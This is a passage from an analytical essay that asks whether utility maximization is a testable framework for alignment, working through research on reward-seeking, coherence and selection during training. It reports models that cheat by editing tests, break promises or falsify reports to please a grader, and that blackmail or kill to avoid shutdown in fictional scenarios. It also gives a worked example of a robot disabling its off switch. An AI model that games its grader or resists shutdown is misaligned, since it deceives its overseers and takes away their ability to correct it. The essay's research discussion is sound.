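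Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested it by splitting errors into two parts. In the simplest case, where the answer is a number,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter when it repeats the same task. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the model's error that comes from variance its error-incoherence.

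Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that outputs 12 half the time and 14 the other half has an average answer of 13. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 1, so its error-incoherence is 10%. Another model outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average answer is 10, so its squared bias is 0. Its variance is 9, so its error-incoherence is 100%.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments. They concluded that making models larger is unlikely to remove incoherence by itself.

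This counts against the simple claim that capability brings coherence, but error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 90 and a variance of 10, which gives an error-incoherence of 10%. A larger model with a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 3 has an error-incoherence of 60%, even though its answers vary much less.

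Scattered results also don't show that a system lacks a goal. Somebody who wants to win at rock, paper, scissors should choose at random, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. More worryingly, a model might pursue different harmful goals at different times. Each attempt would be purposeful, but the average over many attempts would show no clear goal.

Consistent errors also don't show that a system has a goal. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has no goal, yet its error-incoherence is zero because its errors don't vary. A developer can use error-incoherence to judge whether the next failure will resemble the last one, but needs a different experiment to find out whether a goal produces the failures.

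The results of Hägele and colleagues are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. A chess player can have perfectly consistent preferences about winning, drawing and losing and still blunder unpredictably in a long game. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will become more coherent therefore has to say whether they mean the systems' preferences, errors or plans.

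### Whether training produces a wish to please the grader

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that a grader scores highly. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code works. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. The framework alone does not specify the model's utility function, but the assumption that the model is reward-seeking specifies much of it.

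Behavior during training can't distinguish these goals as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right, which the researchers discovered only when they moved the coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran this kind of test with over 100 training sequences and over 250 environments unlike those in training.

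Separating a grader's wishes from a developer's is harder. The prompt could state what the grader wants, but models may recognize that they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. If such reasoning counts as reward-seeking, the hypothesis fits any result, whether the model sides with the grader or the user.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by changing what the model believes before the test. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained the model on them. The documents described what a grader rewards but contained no examples of AI systems acting on that information. The new belief should change the model's behavior to match if the model is a reward-seeker, and should make little difference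 otherwise.

The first version of the test didn't work. The researchers had trained some models to please a known authority, to check whether the method could identify it. One of these models was supposed to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law favored a certain style of code, it inferred that the leadership must want the same and changed its style. The method therefore gave much the same result whichever authority the documents described.

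They solved this by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G wants some feature f, such as single quotation marks in code, while the developer D wants the opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

gap = rate(G wants f, D doesn't) − rate(D wants f, G doesn't).

If the first copy uses single quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A positive gap can no longer come from a model's guess that the developer agrees with the grader.

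In Lakatos's terms, this repair was progressive because it led to new predictions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained two models that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues expected both to be more sensitive to the grader than the original models. The average gap for one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in the one based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood also had the impression that the first model had adopted cheating more thoroughly.

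One check went less well, because a model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attributed this to the model's training rather than to their measure. This is Duhem's problem again, and their choice is defensible, because separate checks had shown that this model had learned its role least well, and it had still moved towards users compared with the original model. But their explanation predicts that a better-trained version will side with users, and the measure will deserve more trust if someone confirms this.

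The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of authority pair (drawn from four authorities), coding-style feature (from three) and direction (from two), and gave them 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the rival was the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between authorities other than the grader changed much less. If later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

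The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on a benchmark of longer programming exercises and on tasks that combined code with a moral dilemma.

Højmark and colleagues then used honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its work. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. These are the shares that broke the promise:

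| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty made the model keep its word. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest. In a second task, where the model could gain by falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

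These results support reward-seeking in o3 better than they support habit, because a habit of cheating would not disappear when the model learns something new about its grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and reduced the reward it earned in training. The same kind of intervention would show whether the utilities found by Mazeika and colleagues drive a model's choices.

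Even so, the o3 experiments don't establish the model's ultimate goal. The goal might be the grader's approval itself, or approval might be a way to avoid modification and pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make other goals plausible, all related to what training selects for. One such goal is to be the version of the model that its developers deploy. These goals lead to the same behavior while a grader is watching, but to different behavior when the grader is absent or no longer matters, which is when the difference would be most dangerous.

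The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training also comes from a single run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result is hard to interpret. They needed many attempts to get their documents to work, so if a new model shows no effect, it might not be a reward-seeker, or it might not have absorbed the documents. The warning is fair, but researchers could use it to explain away every negative result. To prevent this, they can first train a copy of the new model to please its grader and check that the method identifies the copy as a reward-seeker. If it does, and the ordinary model still shows no effect, that result should count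 against the claim that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seekers.

### What theories of training predict

Researchers have begun to explain why training makes some traits more common, and they have borrowed from the theory of natural selection to do it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, it is

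change in a trait's share = Cov(w, z).

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance measures how much the two vary together. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and training multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.9. The covariance is then 0.05, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%. The share rises even if the grader was rewarding something else that tends to accompany flattery. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

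If one measures w by comparing the model before and after training, the equation is true by arithmetic, like the statement that organisms with more offspring leave more offspring. It makes testable predictions only when combined with an account of how training changes the probabilities. Soubki and colleagues compared their estimates with models trained by GRPO, a common method that reinforces answers scoring better than others to the same question. The estimates closely tracked how common the traits were in those models. This supports their account of GRPO but not the equation, which would have held whatever the results.

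Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training setups and models. The framework also yields a bolder prediction that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training should favor strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

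Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, split equally among environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can benefit from at most 100 updates. With 500 environments, it can benefit from at most two. A strategy that works in every environment can benefit from all 1,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL* explores the same hypothesis with a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

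Like reward-seeking, careful reading, arithmetic and checking one's work help in almost every environment, and developers would welcome training that favored them. To conclude that reward-seeking spreads because general strategies spread, one has to assume that thinking about the grader increases reward more than these skills do, or increases it further when combined with them.

A proper test of the prediction about variety would train copies of the same model with equal computation on different numbers of environments, then measure how far each copy sides with its grader. If the gap didn't grow with the number of environments, the prediction would fail. The results from o3 don't test this, because they compare earlier and later points of one run. Checking that the decomposition correctly describes past training runs doesn't test it either. Explaining the negative result for Olmo 3 by saying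 that its training was not varied enough would be ad hoc unless someone also said how much variety is enough and found the effect in a model that had it.

### Which assumptions gained support

Of the four assumptions, reward-seeking gained the most specific support, because Højmark and colleagues changed the supposed cause and the behavior changed too. The failure on Olmo 3 weakens the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking in general. Comparisons of 500 outcomes supported the assumption of stable preferences, but the results when Khan and colleagues changed the format counted against it. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, but their errors were not reliably more coherent, which weakens the broad claim that capability brings coherence. GPT's success on revealed-preference tests adds little evidence, since a program that always splits its budget in half would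 also pass.

None of these failures refutes the bare claim that the models maximize utility. If GPT-4o's answers change when a neutral option appears, its utility function can depend on whether that option is present. If a model's errors show no pattern, its utility function may rank them equally. If Olmo 3's utility doesn't depend on its grader, it can depend on something else.

The successes don't confirm the bare claim either, because it would have fitted the opposite results just as well. If the late o3 checkpoint had ignored its grader and obeyed OpenAI's leadership, one could have called it a maximizer of the leadership's approval. Højmark and colleagues could also have made their prediction without mentioning utility, by saying that the model does what it thinks the grader rewards. Mazeika and colleagues relied on utility more, because they needed a number for each outcome to predict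 comparisons that they had not used to fit the formula. Their success supports the version of the framework with fixed outcomes and a fixed formula, which could have failed.

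## Whether an untested framework should guide alignment work

Alignment researchers have to decide how far to rely on utility maximization before anyone can test it on the systems that worry them most. In a written debate in September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that an AI system that pursued its goals hard enough would be very dangerous. But Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had made with expected utility theory, and Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong kind of evidence to ask for.

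### Ngo's request for successful predictions

Ngo first asked whether the theory's record in economics was important evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo program was much deeper evidence, because human brains that evolution had shaped for life on the savanna also got people to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking about predictions.

Yudkowsky said he could point to few novel predictions from expected utility theory, because people had already made its deep predictions for shallower reasons. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Organisms could have wanted to roll down hills instead, so this is a real prediction, even if a skeptic would call it common sense. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and act in ways likely to get them what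 they want most. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another.

Ngo accepted that old observations can support a theory, but he warned that people easily overestimate how well a beautiful theory fits data they have already seen. Evolution explains many obvious facts, but biologists have also derived surprising predictions from it. He expected any deep theory to "shed light in all sorts of unexpected places". When Yudkowsky asked what new prediction had ever come from the idea of probability, Ngo cited the central limit theorem, which implies that the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky said he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed too easy to him. Ngo thought such successes were better than nothing.

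Yudkowsky has a point about old data, since Worrall's standard allows known facts to support a theory. But Yudkowsky's examples don't favor expected utility over its rivals. Hodgson, who doubts that people maximize anything, would also expect people to want some things more than others and look for ways around a regulation.

Yudkowsky also argued that there are only two major data points about general optimization, natural selection and humans. He said researchers can either reason from those two or claim to be too humble to try and rely on unspoken theories instead. Ngo replied that with so few data points, the failure to use the theory to predict anything about them was a serious omission. Both overlooked the Allais paradox, in which many people violate a definite prediction of the theory.

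He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and should follow that guess with less confidence than a map would justify. That is sensible, but he was not very tentative about his conclusions. He put the probability that what he called a miracle would save humanity below 10%, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

He did make one explicit forecast about AI, that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to give weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible paths through time. He also expected that "by default, usually, roughly", it will multiply these weights to divide limited resources among conflicting plans. Ngo did not count this forecast because he had asked for predictions that had already succeeded.

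The forecast has since had some success. The larger language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested in 2025 valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results, which requires something like the multiplication Yudkowsky described. However, those models were only stating preferences and had no resources to divide, and a model that had only learned how people write about risk might answer the same way. The forecast also includes the words "usually" and "roughly", which leave it unclear which result would have counted as a failure.

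### Wentworth's bacteria

John Wentworth answered Ngo's challenge in the discussion that followed with some predictions about bacteria. He called them advance predictions because he had not seen any experiments that tested them.

A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane fats and other supplies, and it can often convert one chemical into another and back. Wentworth predicted that at any time one can assign a value to each of these chemicals, or metabolites, such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

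Suppose a cell can turn A into B by spending a unit of energy, and can turn B back into A for free. Let a and b be the values of the two metabolites, and e the value of the energy. The first reaction avoids a loss only if b ≥ a + e, and the second only if a ≥ b. If both run at once without a loss, then

a ≥ b ≥ a + e,

which is impossible if energy is worth anything. The cell should therefore run at most one of them at a time. Let a be 5 and e be 1. When B is scarce, it might be worth 7. The first reaction then turns 6 into 7 and should run, while the second would turn 7 into 5. When B is plentiful, it might be worth 4, and the cell should do the opposite.

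This contradiction has the same form as the one that refutes utility maximization for Mongin's consumer. It disappears if every metabolite has zero value, so the prediction rules anything out only if we assume that energy is valuable to the cell.

It is easy to see without utility theory that a loop of two reactions wastes energy. The values are more useful in a cell with hundreds of reactions, where a wasteful loop might pass through a dozen of them, because one list of values would rule out all such loops.

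Wentworth sketched a second prediction, which involves probability. An organism should value a stored resource, such as fat, at a weighted average of what the resource would be worth in each environment the organism might soon face, and the weights should be the same for every resource. Suppose fat is worth 10 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty. If the organism values stored fat at 4, it is giving famine a weight of 25%, because 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. If another stored resource is worth 6 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, the organism should then value it at 3. If the organism values it at 5 instead, the implied weight for famine is 75%, and the prediction fails.

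Wentworth added that if his prediction about reactions failed, biologists would most likely discover that the cell was using the energy for something useful that nobody had yet understood. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected that the theory then seemed to fit any result, and asked which observations could count against it. Wentworth answered that his expectation of an undiscovered use was itself a prediction. If biologists investigated an anomaly and found nothing new, he said, that would count very heavily against expected utility theory.

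This is a fair answer as long as somebody decides how hard to look. Le Verrier made the same kind of fallback prediction when he proposed the planet Vulcan, and astronomers didn't give up Newton's theory when they failed to find it. An unknown use for energy is even harder to rule out than an unknown planet, because we can't check for it with a telescope.

Biologists do find loops of this kind, which they call futile cycles. In one, an enzyme uses energy to attach a second phosphate group to a sugar, and another enzyme removes it. Cells usually slow one enzyme down when the other is active, as Wentworth would expect, but sometimes both run. Some biologists have suggested that bumblebees use this cycle to warm their flight muscles. A cycle can also help a cell respond quickly. If 100 molecules per second go forward and 90 come back, the net flow is 10. Raising the forward flow by a tenth,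 to 110, doubles the net flow to 20.

Wentworth had already warned that his values leave out the benefit of a quick response. He expected many exceptions in cells' signaling networks, but few in metabolism. Heat and speed are hidden uses of the sort he predicted. But it's easy to think of a possible use, so an anomaly should count as explained only if biologists show that the cell benefits from it.

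### Bacteria that evolved toward a computed optimum

An experiment from 19 years before the debate comes close to testing Wentworth's prediction. *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution* (Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson, 2002) used a computer model of the chemical reactions in a common gut bacterium. The model calculates which mix of reactions would produce the most growth from a given supply of food and oxygen. The researchers did not adjust the model to fit their measurements.

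On malate and several other foods, the bacteria already grew at close to the maximum rate the model predicted, but on glycerol they grew far more slowly than that. The researchers suspected that this strain had never had to compete for survival on glycerol. If so, competition should raise its growth rate to the predicted maximum. They grew the bacteria on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations, repeatedly moving part of the culture to fresh medium so that faster-growing mutants could take over. The growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, close to the model's prediction, and the doubling time fell from three hours to about an hour and a quarter. A second culture reached nearly the same end point by a different path, and another 20 days brought no change in either.

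Before they evolved, the bacteria grown on glycerol were wasteful, and the waste served no hidden purpose. This anomaly should have counted against expected utility theory by the standard Wentworth gave Shimi. To avoid that conclusion, a defender of the theory has to add that its prediction applies only to cells that have adapted to their food. Ibarra and colleagues had made a similar repair to their own model. Their repair was progressive in Lakatos's sense because it led to a new prediction that could have failed but didn't.

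The experiment bears on Wentworth's values because the model uses linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under fixed limits. A standard theorem about such problems implies that each metabolite can be assigned a value such that, at the optimum, every reaction that would lose value is switched off, unless the model forces the cell to run it. A cell at the computed optimum therefore does what Wentworth predicted. But Ibarra and colleagues measured only the bacteria's growth rate and their uptake of food and oxygen, so they could not tell whether the reactions inside the cells matched the model.

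*The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* (Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues, 2013) measured the reactions more directly by tracing labeled carbon atoms through the cell. Seven populations evolved for 900 generations on lactate, a poor food for this species, and taken together, their reactions moved toward the computed optimum. Ten others evolved on glucose for 50,000 generations and moved slightly away from it. These ten grew 45% faster than their ancestor on average, but their mix of reactions became 0.8% less efficient by the model's measure. Harcombe and colleagues concluded that most of the faster growth came from taking in food more quickly, which the model cannot predict.

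Harcombe and colleagues tried several other quantities that the bacteria on glucose might have been maximizing, such as the energy obtained from each unit of food, and none of them had increased either. The same kind of model has also failed for another species, *Lactobacillus plantarum*, which went on producing lactate when the model predicted a different pathway with a higher yield (Teusink, Wiersma and colleagues, 2009, *Understanding the Adaptive Growth Strategy of Lactobacillus plantarum by In Silico Optimisation*).

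Ibarra and colleagues made their prediction from chemistry and natural selection, without using utility theory. The prices follow from the optimum, and nobody needed them to find it. The result does support an idea that alignment researchers rely on, that strong selection for something measurable can bring a system close to the best way of achieving it. Harcombe and colleagues suggest that this works best when the system starts far from the optimum. But a bacterium that uses glycerol efficiently doesn't plan ahead or resist anyone, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a well-trained AI system would.

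### The complaint about unfalsifiable stories

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that such a system will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher version of Ngo's complaint, objecting that the book presents no theory that data could refute. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, and their financial interest in the question is a reason to check their argument carefully, though it doesn't refute the argument.

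Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of deep learning that also makes testable predictions about existing systems, not for proof from a superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behavior weak evidence, because many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody.

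Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of "alien drives" in the misbehavior of existing models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery and antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues find all of these behaviors distinctly human. Neither side had said beforehand which kinds of misbehavior would count as alien, so the list does little to settle the disagreement.

Good behavior by today's models may be weak evidence that more powerful ones will behave well. S.K.'s line-by-line reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, points out that no known model could live independently of people or take over. A model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now.

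This makes good behavior weak evidence, but not worthless if misbehavior still counts as evidence. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of behaving well in some test if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and a 99% chance if they are wrong. Someone who starts out 50% confident that they are right should drop to 49% after seeing good behavior and rise to 83% after seeing bad behavior. S.K.'s position is therefore consistent. But if good behavior were equally likely either way, bad behavior would be too, and the blackmail would not be evidence for either view. Anyone who cites the blackmail as evidence must therefore also count good behavior as at least weak evidence for the opposite view.

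Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can shape an organism's motives only through its genes, whereas training adjusts all the connections in a network directly, so they conclude that developers mostly get what they train for. One reader answered that developers make these adjustments using a scoring rule and an update method that are both simple enough to fit easily into DNA. The reader seems right that adjusting every connection is not the same as controlling motives, since training also adjusted all the connections in the agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin.

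Other defenders say that an end point can be easier to predict than the steps toward it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. That is true, but the same half-life implies that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which anyone can check. Someone who knows why an end point is likely can usually predict something that should happen earlier.

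The rival view is no easier to test. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way they have made other technologies safe, by finding problems and fixing them in the next version. They point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. S.K. would expect the same of models too weak to win, so we can't use this progress to determine which view is right about stronger models.

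### The cost of waiting for a decisive test

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that powerful AI would cause human extinction, the experiment that proved it would also kill everyone. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) takes no position on whether AI will cause extinction, but argues that nobody should test this empirically unless already confident that it won't. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any extinction risk.

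They therefore considered whether researchers could instead use a mathematical model to examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal will lead to human extinction if a system pursues it to the extreme. They worked out what a model would need to be useful for evaluating the usual argument for this hypothesis. An agent in the model must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything around it. The model must include some outcome that represents extinction, and human well-being must depend on smaller parts, so a game with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" would be too simple. The agent must also have some realistic way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or acting through other people.

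Each of these requirements makes the model more complicated, but experts can prove things with it only if they can work out the agent's best strategy. They can do that for simple games but not for anything like the real world. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be "invisible to current scientific methods" whether or not it is real.

When a test is this dangerous or difficult, it can make sense to act without one. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of value and some precaution would halve its probability. If the precaution uses up 1 unit, it is worthwhile when the catastrophe's probability is above 0.2%. If it uses up 100 units, the probability has to be above 20%. The danger of waiting is therefore a good argument for precautions that use few resources, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects no sign of being monitored. It is a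 much weaker argument for precautions that use many, unless someone has good grounds for thinking a catastrophe is likely.

How long to wait also depends on how suddenly AI systems become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because a method that works on weak systems has to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range of capability between a powerless system and one that can take over. They compare the systems in between to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't conquer the world. Developers could learn from these systems' failures.

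That lesson would be most useful if a system's behavior does not change once it becomes able to win. Researchers could partly test this with fictional documents like those that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. They could give one copy of a model documents implying that it could escape its developers' control, and another copy documents implying that it couldn't. If only the first copy misbehaved, good behavior from weak models would be poor evidence about strong ones. If neither misbehaved, and the researchers had first checked that the first copy believed it could escape, S.K.'s argument would be somewhat weaker.

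### The record of utility maximization in alignment

None of these writers worked through Lakatos's questions for utility maximization in alignment, so the following appraisal is not a summary of anyone else's.

The hard core is roughly that sufficiently capable AI systems will act as if they maximize the expected value of some function of outcomes in the world. Its supporters have not agreed on one statement of it. When Ngo asked for predictions, Yudkowsky described the theory as little more than the claim that people want things and expect their actions to have effects. The argument for catastrophe depends on a stronger claim, that AI systems will have lasting goals about the world and will defend them. The plentiful evidence for Yudkowsky's version hardly supports this stronger claim.

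The protective belt contains hypotheses about how developers will build AI, how training produces goals, what those goals concern and how quickly capabilities will grow. Yudkowsky's early writing heavily emphasized AI that improves itself. Deep learning then advanced greatly by a less exotic method, as developers used much more computing power for training. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his own argument about self-improvement was still correct and that he expected self-improvement to matter later, but that other things had happened first. Ngo replied that the argument had relied on the unstated assumption that nothing else would make it less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed.

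Yudkowsky admitted the mistake in public and said he might be making similar ones, as Lakatos asked of people who defend a struggling programme. But his revision explained a surprise after it had happened, and he did not derive a new prediction from it, so the revision was not progress by Lakatos's standard.

The framework has been most useful for suggesting what to study. Suppose a robot gets 10 points of utility for finishing a job and 0 otherwise, and there is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its expected utility is 5 points. If it can disable the switch but loses 1 point for doing so, its expected utility rises to 9. The calculation is much the same for almost any job, so a system could resist shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, long before any AI system could have understood what an off switch was.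 Researchers could therefore start on the problem before a failure forced them to, which is what Lakatos wanted from a positive heuristic.

The framework doesn't deserve credit for every problem that alignment researchers now study. Engineers who trained systems with rewards noticed early on that such systems exploit badly designed rewards. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding toward a goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point. The engineers discovered this by watching, without needing a theory of ideal agents.

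The predictions have a mixed record. The most striking success is that several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a fictional scenario that Anthropic set up, as Omohundro's argument suggests. Barnett and colleagues would say that humans also try to survive, and the models learned from human writing. One could distinguish the two explanations by telling a model that another system will finish its job if it is switched off. A model that resists shutdown only for the sake of the job should then accept it, while one that imitates a character afraid of dying should still resist. The predictions about coherence did less well. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, but their errors were not reliably more consistent.

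A rival account is that models first learn to imitate people and then learn whatever their training rewards. It explains the flattery and the cheating at least as well, and it predicts more specifically how current models will misbehave. Utility maximization may still explain future systems better, if long training on difficult tasks makes them pursue goals more consistently and imitate people less. Its supporters could make this claim testable by predicting how much more consistent such systems will be, and on which tasks. So far the programme has raised problems that turned out to be worth studying, but its supporters have seldom said in advance which results would count against it.

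### Finding possible failures and assigning probabilities

A framework can be useful for finding possible failures even if it can't be used to estimate how likely they are. To justify testing for resistance to shutdown, researchers only need a plausible way for it to happen. If they are wrong, they have wasted an experiment. The example of the robot with the off switch is enough to justify the test, even though many utility functions, including one that rewards being switched off, would lead to different behavior.

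We can't say that resistance is likely without knowing which utility functions training tends to produce, and the framework doesn't specify this. People sometimes try to estimate it by counting goals. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, write that most goals that could make an AI system act friendly would end badly if it pursued them hard. Suppose there are 100 such goals and only one is safe. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of a safe system is 1%. If training is 1,000 times as likely to produce the safe goal as any particular one of the others, the chance is 1,000/1,099, or about 91%. The count is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about training.

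The same objection applies to anyone who uses the framework to argue that the risk is tiny. Shah showed that some utility functions are harmless, but developers won't necessarily get those. The failure of the book's argument isn't evidence of safety either, so Barnett and colleagues can't conclude from it that the risk is low. They need evidence about training, such as the improvement they cite in how well models follow instructions.

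Researchers can collect such evidence on a small scale. They could decide what counts as a harmful goal, train many small models by the same method, and count how many acquire one. If 3 out of 200 did, the rate would be roughly 1.5% for small models trained that way. Applying that rate to a much more capable system would mean assuming that it stays the same as models become more capable, which researchers could check by repeating the count on larger models.
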